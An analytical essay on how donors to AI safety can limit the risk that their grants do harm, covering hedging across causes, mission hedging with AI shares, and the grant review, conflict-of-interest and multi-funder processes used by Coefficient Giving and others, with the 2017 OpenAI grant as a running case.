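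Berger's main argument was about feedback. He suspected that long-term work is harmed more than people assume by lacking the kind of feedback available in other causes. Funding for campaigns against caging hens grew more than tenfold because funders could see the first campaigns working. If the US prison population had still been growing after five years of criminal justice reform grants, Open Philanthropy would have had reason to doubt those grants. A randomised trial can show that a new type of bed net is 20% more effective than the old one.

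A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a programme has a 60% chance of doing 1 unit of good a year and a 40% chance of doing 1 unit of harm. If the funder has to commit for ten years, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the funder can tell after a year whether the programme is harmful, and stop it if so, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6. The programme is equally likely to be harmful in both cases, but stopping it after a year reduces the harm from 10 units to 1.

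However, feedback reveals only the effects that someone measures. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that people who fix faults in existing AI systems also learn quickly whether the fix worked, and Berger agreed that this work was valuable. But they can't learn from a successful fix whether the improved system will speed up the race between labs. Similarly, researchers running a trial of bed nets can count the children who survive without learning how their survival affects population growth or the number of farmed animals.

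Berger also wanted more attention to how work on extinction could backfire. Suppose such work gets 1,000 people to think about the far future, and one of them decides it would be better if humanity ended. If destroying the future is 1,000 times easier than protecting it, that one person outweighs the other 999. Berger offered this as a possibility, without saying how likely it was.

Berger admitted that similar doubts apply to his own field. In his example, someone who saved a neighbour's life 10,000 years ago might have sped up history by a millionth of a year, so that perhaps a hundred more people are alive today. That unpredictable effect could be far larger than the rescue itself. He thought cluelessness "cuts against basically everything", and was not confident that better health and faster economic growth improve the long-run future. Technology may add to the danger over the next few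 centuries, although he thought it clearly reduces the danger over a million years, since people without it could not stop an asteroid.

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that bed nets, too, are close to 50/50 between good and harm when all their future effects are counted, which supports the same conclusion. He thought that how far ahead a donor looks matters more than the fact that people agree more widely about goals in global health.

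A fair comparison has to judge both causes over the same period. Someone who judges AI safety grants by their effects over the next billion years and bed nets by their effects over the next five will find the nets much safer, but mostly because the periods differ.

Berger's case is a good one over the next few decades, and he still holds a version of it. Coefficient Giving reports that he sees GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants as a "modestly valuable" addition to its own worldview diversification. He was comparing them with riskier grants for global health policy and research, not with AI grants.

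### Covering each kind of harm

St Jules shows how a donor could build a mixture of causes that protects against harm, using an example in which global health is one of the risky causes. Saving and enriching people's lives may lead them to eat more meat, which is bad for farmed animals, and the effects on wild animals could be good or bad. The table gives ranges he invented for the expected effects of each unit of money. The three columns need not share a scale.

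| Spending | Humans | Farmed animals | Wild animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit on global health | 100 to 200 | −300 to 50 | −50 to 50 |
| 1 unit on farmed animals | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 | −100 to 100 |
| 1 unit on wild animals | −10 to 10 | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 1, 4 and 5 units respectively | 10 to 290 | 50 to 4,100 | 50 to 5,450 |

Each cause on its own could harm at least one of the three groups, but the mixture in the last row benefits all three even in the worst case. For example, the worst case for farmed animals is −300 + 4 × 100 − 5 × 10 = 50.

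Nicolas, a commenter on the post, objected that the mixture is unnecessary if the columns share a scale. The worst cases then add up to −250 per unit for global health, −10 for farmed animals and +80 for wild animals. A donor who wants to be sure of doing good can give all ten units to wild animals and get at least 800, while the mixture guarantees only 110. In general, if the worst effects of a mixture's parts add up to a positive number, at least one part must have a positive worst case by itself.

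St Jules accepted this for his example but gave two replies. First, donors may have no common scale for comparing people with other species. Second, two causes could be linked so that each might do anything from 1 unit of harm to 2 units of good, but together they always do 1 unit of good. He conceded that such a perfect link is unrealistic. It is the only case here like the umbrella seller's, because one cause does well exactly when the other does badly.

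Bed nets fail St Jules's test as a hedge for AI grants. If those grants might raise the risk of extinction, the donor needs to offset them with something that reliably lowers it, and funding bed nets as well barely changes the worst case for extinction risk. St Jules thinks his approach would move money away from both global health and extinction risk, towards helping animals and preventing extreme suffering in the future. A donor who wants to minimise regret might still split a budget between AI and bed nets, even though neither hedges the other.

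### Hedging within AI safety

The most promising hedges for an AI grant are other AI grants that do good if the first one backfires. Suppose a donor is considering a grant for safety research that labs will use, and the labs are equally likely to be responsible or reckless. The grant does 10 units of good if they are responsible and 6 units of harm if they are reckless and the research only encourages them to release dangerous systems sooner. A campaign to slow AI down does 8 units of good if the labs are reckless and 2 units of harm if they are responsible, perhaps by delaying useful systems or helping a less careful rival catch up.

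| Use of the money | Labs are responsible | Labs are reckless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| Campaign to slow AI down | −2 | 8 | 3 |
| Half to each | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Half to research, half to bed nets worth 1 | 5.5 | −2.5 | 1.5 |

Splitting the money between research and the campaign does good in both cases, while splitting it between research and bed nets could still result in a loss. The campaign alone does the most good on average, slightly more than the split with research, so a donor who cares only about expected value should fund the campaign and accept the risk. These numbers are invented, and with others the difference could be much larger.

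Opposed grants can also cancel each other out. A donor who pays one group to support a bill and another to fight it may spend twice as much and change nothing. The hedge works only if whichever group turns out to be helpful does more good than the other does harm.

Wiblin and Karnofsky discussed a hard case of this kind. Having fewer AI projects under tighter control may lower the risk of an AI takeover, but spreading AI widely makes it harder for a small group of people to seize power. Wiblin suggested looking for policies that reduce one danger without adding much to the other, or preparing policies for both approaches and choosing between them later. Karnofsky doubted that keeping options open works in politics, because a government may use a new power in ways its designers never wanted. A funder that supports work on both sets of policies can't control which one the government adopts,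 or when.

### Can many projects average out the errors?

Karnofsky's point that errors average out across many projects depends on the errors being independent. If 10,000 independent projects each have a 51% chance of adding 1 unit of good and a 49% chance of subtracting 1, their total averages 200. Its standard deviation (roughly how far it usually is from that average) is about √10,000 = 100, so the total is positive about 98% of the time.

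This result doesn't hold if all the projects depend on the same uncertain assumptions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they are right, in which case each project has a 56% chance of helping, and a 50% chance that they are wrong, in which case each has a 46% chance. Each project still has a 51% chance overall, but the total will now be close to either +1,200 or −800, so the chance that it is positive falls from 98% to about 50%. The correlation between any two projects is only about 0.01, far too weak to notice by comparing a handful of grants.

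Funding people who disagree with each other can protect a donor much better than funding more people who agree. If 5,000 of the projects rest on the opposite assumptions, half of the field adds about 600 units and the other half subtracts about 400, whichever set of assumptions is right. The average total is 200 again, and the chance that it is positive returns to about 98%.

This hedge works only against mistakes that the two camps don't share. Advocates of a slowdown and researchers inside the labs disagree on much, but both draw attention to how powerful AI could become. If that attention does more harm than good, as Berger's worry about 1,000 people suggests it might, both camps could be wrong.

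Adding up the benefits of projects also assumes that each one helps regardless of how the others do. Karnofsky gave a counterexample from computer security. If ten companies have similar models and three of them prevent theft, a determined government can steal from one of the other seven, so the world gains little. By contrast, protecting only three companies against sabotage still helps, because their models remain very useful even if attackers sabotage the other seven. A funder that wants partial success to count should lean towards projects like sabotage protection.

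### Donors whose wealth depends on AI

Some donors already have a kind of hedge in their investments. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, Roth Tran (2017) asked how much a charity should invest in companies whose activities it opposes. Charities usually either sell such shares or ignore the conflict. She proposed a third approach, mission hedging. For example, a foundation that fights lung cancer could buy extra tobacco shares so that it would have more money in years when more people smoke.

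In her basic model, a foundation divides its endowment among assets, and an outside shock then changes both their returns and the level of the bad activity. The foundation spends what it has to reduce that activity. Moving a little money from one asset to another changes the expected good by

(average value of a dollar × extra expected return) + covariance of the value of a dollar with the extra return

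The covariance is positive if the second asset tends to pay more when money does more good. Suppose AI is equally likely to advance fast or slowly, and a dollar spent on safety does 3 units of good if it advances fast and 1 if it advances slowly. An ordinary fund turns $100 into $110 in both cases. AI shares turn it into $150 if AI is fast and $60 if it is slow. The shares earn $5 less on average, but the donor does an average of 255 units of good with them and 220 with the fund. The formula gives the same gain from switching, 2 × (−5) + 45 = 35, where 2 is the average good done per dollar and 45 is the covariance.

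With these returns, AI shares are better only if money does at least 25% more good when AI advances quickly. Tallinn has made this kind of argument for his own investments, saying that his philanthropy is more needed if AI advances faster.

However, mission hedging protects a donor's budget without reducing the risk that their grants do harm. Roth Tran's model assumes that spending more always reduces the bad activity. If a dollar of safety funding instead does 1 unit of harm when AI is fast and 1 unit of good when it is slow, the ordinary fund has no net effect on average, while AI shares lead to 45 units of harm because they give the donor the most money when AI is fast and grants do harm. *A generalized strategy of mission hedging* recommends the approach for AI partly because many people are quite certain that AI safety is among the most pressing causes, but a donor who is unsure whether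 safety grants do good or harm lacks that certainty.

Even for a confident donor, the financial case is mixed. *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress* found that mission hedging was usually worse than holding a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money. Across dozens of industries, the correlation between revenue and share returns was only about 0.2. Semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on AI benchmarks, hardly more than the 0.15 for the American stock market as a whole. Ordinary hedging works better because a company's profit can be very sensitive to the price of what it buys. If a baker has a 10% profit margin and wheat is the only cost, a 5% rise in wheat prices wipes out nearly half the profit. A 5% change in AI progress makes much less difference to a safety donor.

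Those correlations date from before ChatGPT, when investors could hardly buy shares in a company that did little besides AI. The link may be stronger now, but nobody seems to have repeated the calculation.

The American Economic Association (2019) quotes Roth Tran as calling her strategy "a specific strategy for specific foundations", and gives universities as an example of institutions whose goals are too broad for it. Many AI safety donors have a similar problem, because they also fund other causes. *AI stocks could crash* points out that Good Ventures appears to hold shares in Meta and that other donors own stakes in Anthropic. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving wrote that much of the future money it expects depends on "extremely volatile assets" and may never arrive.

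For such a donor, a fall in AI shares would cut the budgets for both bed nets and AI safety. If the shares fell because AI had stalled, there might be less need for safety work, but children would still need protection from malaria. Splitting grants between the two causes doesn't reduce this risk, because the same shares pay for both. By Roth Tran's reasoning, the donor could keep AI shares to pay for safety work but should sell the shares meant for global health, or give that money away sooner.

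## What have funders done about the risk?

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, is expanding its AI giving quickly. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, written by Alexander Berger in March 2026, gives smaller figures of $46 million for 2024 and $157 million for 2025. These cover only technical AI safety, which is research on making AI systems safe. The September totals also include security and fieldbuilding, which received another $122 million in 2024 and $194 million in 2025. The capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, so it probably accounts for most of that $194 million.

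### Is there a limit on AI's share?

Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published a cap on AI's share of its giving. Berger warned in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, but only because grantmakers were short of time and some would spend it starting new organizations, which takes more work per dollar. By September the plan was to "keep scaling as long as we keep finding opportunities worth backing". Staff time and the supply of good proposals still limit the budget in practice.

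Worldview diversification constrains Coefficient Giving's AI budget somewhat. Berger wrote that the organization still faces some zero-sum choices between worldviews. But nearly all of its funds had more to spend in 2026, so its AI budget could grow without cuts to other causes.

The most visible growth was in global health. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, about as much as it expects to spend on AI safety. None of the reasons Coefficient Giving gave concerned AI grants doing harm, though a donor who wanted to limit AI to half of their giving might have made the same change.

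It did this mainly because it expects much more money for global health in the next few years, from Good Ventures and others. It thinks funders save the most lives by spreading their spending over time, so that the best opportunities get funded every year. If a lot of money is coming, they should spend more now. Charities also need time to hire and expand before they can use larger sums. Good Ventures has long wanted to spend faster, and the possibility that AI will make the world much richer is another reason not to wait.

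GiveWell got the money partly because Coefficient Giving wanted the two organizations to have the same funding bar, the minimum amount of good a grant has to do per dollar. If one has a higher bar, moving money to it does more good. Coefficient Giving had halved its bar for global health, so a health grant now has to save a year of healthy life for about $100, up from about $50. The new bar is roughly 4.5 on GiveWell's scale, and GiveWell's was still 6. GiveWell can also spend large sums with little extra work for Coefficient Giving's staff.

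Another of Berger's reasons was that GiveWell's safer grants add a little worldview diversification. His colleague Otis Reid, whom Coefficient Giving lists as its executive director for global health and wellbeing, rejected this because he thinks the comparison of funding bars already accounts for it. If a GiveWell grant and a policy grant were expected to do equal good per dollar, Berger would lean towards the GiveWell grant, while Reid would have no preference.

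Coefficient Giving also called the increase in GiveWell's allocation a one-off surge. If that allocation fell back to $175 million while AI safety stayed at $1 billion, AI safety's share of the two would rise from half to 85%. A donor with a 50% cap would then have to cut AI safety funding or find something else to fund.

### What would have stopped the 2017 grant?

A cap limits how much a funder gives, but the same people still choose the grants. Suppose a funder ranks $40 million of AI proposals, with $30 million for a lab at the top and $10 million for small research groups below it. A $30 million cap would remove the research groups and keep the lab. Open Philanthropy thought very highly of the OpenAI grant, so a cap might well have cut its other AI grants first.

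A well-worded rule against funding frontier labs would have stopped Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI. The rule would have had to cover any group that advances the state of the art, which was one of Open Philanthropy's reasons for choosing OpenAI, because a ban on funding AI companies would not have applied to what was then a nonprofit. Coefficient Giving does not seem to have a public rule of either kind. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, it can support for-profit companies when a project has a charitable purpose. Funders would give up less by adopting such a rule today than in 2017, because labs with billions of dollars have little reason to trade influence for a grant. But the rule would not prevent harm from research done elsewhere that labs then use.

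Some funders screen each proposal for possible harm. The Cooperative AI Foundation pays for research on how AI systems can cooperate, and its *Assessment Criteria* include whether a project might help to develop more dangerous systems and whether the applicants are managing that risk properly. The foundation also marks down work with a large commercial value because someone else would probably do it soon anyway, which makes donors less likely to pay for research that companies would have funded.

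Coefficient Giving has screened for harm in at least one programme. In its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, it judged applicants partly on whether they had identified the main ways their project could fail or backfire. It did not require projects to be free of risk. This criterion tests applicants' judgement, but they won't list dangers they have overlooked. Coefficient Giving's list of topics for a typical grant investigation includes a project's likely impact, challenges, budget and logistics, but not possible harm.

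Open Philanthropy's public case for the OpenAI grant does not discuss whether the funder's money or endorsement might speed up AI. It does mention Open Philanthropy's concern that OpenAI's early emphasis on spreading AI as widely as possible might prove to be a mistake. A compulsory question about harm would have made Open Philanthropy record a prediction about acceleration too, which later critics could have checked. It might not have changed the decision, because Karnofsky was willing to accept some harm for larger benefits, and he expected the benefits of this partnership to be large.

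Staged funding limits how much a funder can lose before it learns whether a project works. In its AI governance programme, Coefficient Giving usually preferred to start with $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, then renew the grant, perhaps at a larger size, if the project went well. MATS grew this way. It received its first grant, of $250,000, in 2019, when it was a side project run by students, and it now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each.

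OpenAI was due to get $10 million a year from the start. Open Philanthropy planned yearly reviews, but its published terms do not make the second and third payments depend on them. Even if the terms had done so, the first payment was enough to secure the endorsement and the board seat. If Open Philanthropy paid every March, the last payment came in early 2019, before OpenAI had built GPT-3 or ChatGPT. Reviewers then would have had little of the evidence that critics now cite.

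Restricting how OpenAI could use the money might have done more, since it had first asked about funding for safety research. The AI governance programme set a higher standard for unrestricted grants than for specific projects, and expected an organization's plans to resemble its past successes. OpenAI was little more than a year old and would have struggled to meet that standard.

Conflict-of-interest rules would have targeted the grant's most unusual features. Open Philanthropy disclosed Karnofsky's ties to OpenAI staff but also counted the existing informal relationships as an advantage because they would make communication easier. Under Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, the legal team reviews such ties and recommends a remedy, such as having the investigator tell the other approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer or taking the investigator off the grant. The policy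 also discourages staff from joining grantees' boards, because directors owe loyalty to the organization they help run. It suggests that staff attend as observers or give feedback instead.

If Open Philanthropy had followed this policy in 2017, it would at least have had to justify Karnofsky's board seat as an exception. But Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, and a reviewer who worked for him might not have felt free to object. The policy is also aimed at staff, and its public summary restricts their personal investments but does not cover those of funders, such as Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic.

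Outsiders now know less about such ties than they did then. In August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures and removed most of the old ones from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that some disclosures seemed to intrude on people's privacy. Staff still have to disclose ties internally, and some ties become public anyway. For example, Berger mentions in his letter that his wife joined MATS, a Coefficient Giving grantee, in December. But if staff investigating a new grant lived with two of the grantee's researchers, the public might never learn of it.

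A published review of the 2017 OpenAI grant could have improved later grants. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers usually check in with grantees about every six months and by default do not ask for formal written reports. This saves grantees work and probably makes them more candid, but it leaves other donors with no way to learn from mistakes. One critic of the grant argued that public reflection on what went wrong would improve AI grantmaking more than hiring more talent would.

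### Faster approval

As of September 2026, a typical Coefficient Giving grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. Under the standard process, an investigation takes one to three months, or four to six for a complex grant. The investigator's manager and senior leaders then decide. The outside foundations that legally make the grants do further checks, but more than 99.5% of approved grants have gone through.

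The new process can be very quick. Twelve days after first talking to the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the institute he founded, which encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants of more than $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026, and it wants to "bet big from the start" when it has high conviction.

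Requiring fewer sign-offs is more likely to let harmful grants through when reviewers judge independently. Suppose each reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing a serious danger. Two who judge independently will both miss it 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and four will all miss it 13% of the time. But if the later reviewers rely on the investigator's write-up, they will probably overlook whatever the investigator overlooked, so removing two of them makes little difference.

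Delay also has drawbacks. Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and a safety project that starts three months late might miss its chance to be useful. It says it sped up approval, especially for grants clearly above its funding bar. That makes sense if the main danger is wasted money, but it protects less against harm, because a grant can look far above the bar to people who have missed how it might backfire, as the OpenAI grant probably did. Berger's letter described a safer version, with shorter checks for lower-risk grants.

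Two examples in the discussion of *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023), by a Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker, show when screening is worthwhile. For each, a commenter from Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, imagined 100 projects, 95 of which achieve nothing. In the first, one project does 1,000 units of good and four do 100 units of harm each. In the second, two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each.

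Suppose screening blocks half of the harm but also loses a quarter of the good, through delay and mistaken rejections.

| | Total without screening | Harm prevented | Good lost | Total with screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 600 | 200 | 250 | 550 |
| Second example | −1,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 0 |

The commenter was answering the objection that a start-up investor can lose only the money they put in, while a grant can do far more damage than its cost. They thought the first example was more realistic because the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm. That is probably right for most AI safety grants, but a funder should want the slower process for the few that could give labs a major new technique or help found a new lab.

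The largest of the new grants may carry this risk. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. It is the funder's biggest AI safety grant, more than five times the size of the OpenAI grant. Irving's earlier work on RLHF and on DeepMind's first large language model qualifies him well for alignment research, but it also shows how such research can advance capabilities. The announcement does not mention capability spillover, though staff may have examined it privately.

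### Several funders

Coefficient Giving is much larger than any comparable funder of AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organizes grants for Jaan Tallinn, expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 round. That is at most 4% of what Coefficient Giving plans to commit. If Coefficient Giving misjudges a grantee, often no other funder can replace the money. Grantees may also hesitate to criticize it, and some have reportedly asked in strategy meetings what it would think of their plans.

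More funders would make it easier for good but unusual projects to find support, but also for harmful ones, because a harmful project needs only one funder to misjudge it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. If each funder independently has a 50% chance of backing a good project and a 10% chance of backing a harmful one, going from one funder to five raises the good project's chance of support from 50% to about 97%, and the harmful project's from 10% to about 41%.

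| Who has to approve | Good project gets money | Harmful project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| The only funder | 50% | 10% |
| Any one of five funders | 97% | 41% |
| At least two of five | 81% | 8% |
| At least three of five | 50% | 1% |

Five funders who ignore one another back nearly every good project, but they also back about four times as many harmful ones as a single funder would. If a project needs support from two of the five, more good projects and fewer harmful ones get funded than with a single funder. Real funders will gain less than this, because they read the same arguments and hire from the same small group of people.

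The Survival and Flourishing Fund comes closer to the second row. In 2024, twelve recommenders advised Tallinn, each estimating how much good every extra dollar would do at each organization. According to the *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the process favours grants that at least one recommender is excited about over grants that everyone likes. Recommenders can publicly object to a grant, but this does not block it. Two objected to a grant for the Charter Cities Institute, which was still on the final list, at $119,000. Tallinn can also adjust the final amounts. The Long-Term Future Fund has followed a similar principle, setting a high bar for one manager to veto a grant that another supports.

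The ARM Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, requires broader agreement. According to the fund's *Our grantmaking process*, its managers score each application from −5 to +5, and the average has to pass a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. If two managers give +5 and a third gives −5, the average is 1.7 and the fund rejects the grant. This gives weight to a strong objection, but it will also block some good projects that divide opinion. Neither rule prevents a rejected applicant from going to another funder.

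The Long-Term Future Fund once turned down a proposal full of fashionable terms and endorsements that its managers could not distinguish from ordinary capabilities research. Other funders have since backed many of the projects on the fund's list of rejections, though the fund does not say whether this was one of them. Some donors gave money to projects because they were confident the fund would support them, although it had already rejected them.

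Funders could prevent some of these mistakes by asking one another about past rejections. The grantmaker explains that funders can't simply publish their reasons, because some involve private information and a public rejection could embarrass an applicant or lead other funders to copy a mistaken judgement. Funders can also be too cautious. The grantmaker had concerns about one applicant, then found that another funder had already paid for the project, apparently with less checking, and that none of the concerns had come true.

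Coefficient Giving shares promising AI governance applications with more than 20 other philanthropists, if the applicants agree. This spreads the cost of a project, but adds little independent judgement when the other donors rely on Coefficient Giving's recommendation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does more to try to make grantees independent. Its matching pledges reward grantees for raising money from other donors (*SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*).

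The wealth of Anthropic's founders could soon create several more large funders. Grantees would then depend less on Coefficient Giving, but the new funders might share its assumptions, and their money would come from a frontier lab.

Having more safety funders probably would not have kept money from OpenAI in 2017, since it already had other donors. But it might have weakened the grant's endorsement of OpenAI, which Ben Hoffman feared newcomers would take as a sign that the experts agreed. Newcomers would have had more reason to doubt that if a second large safety funder had considered the same grant and publicly declined it.
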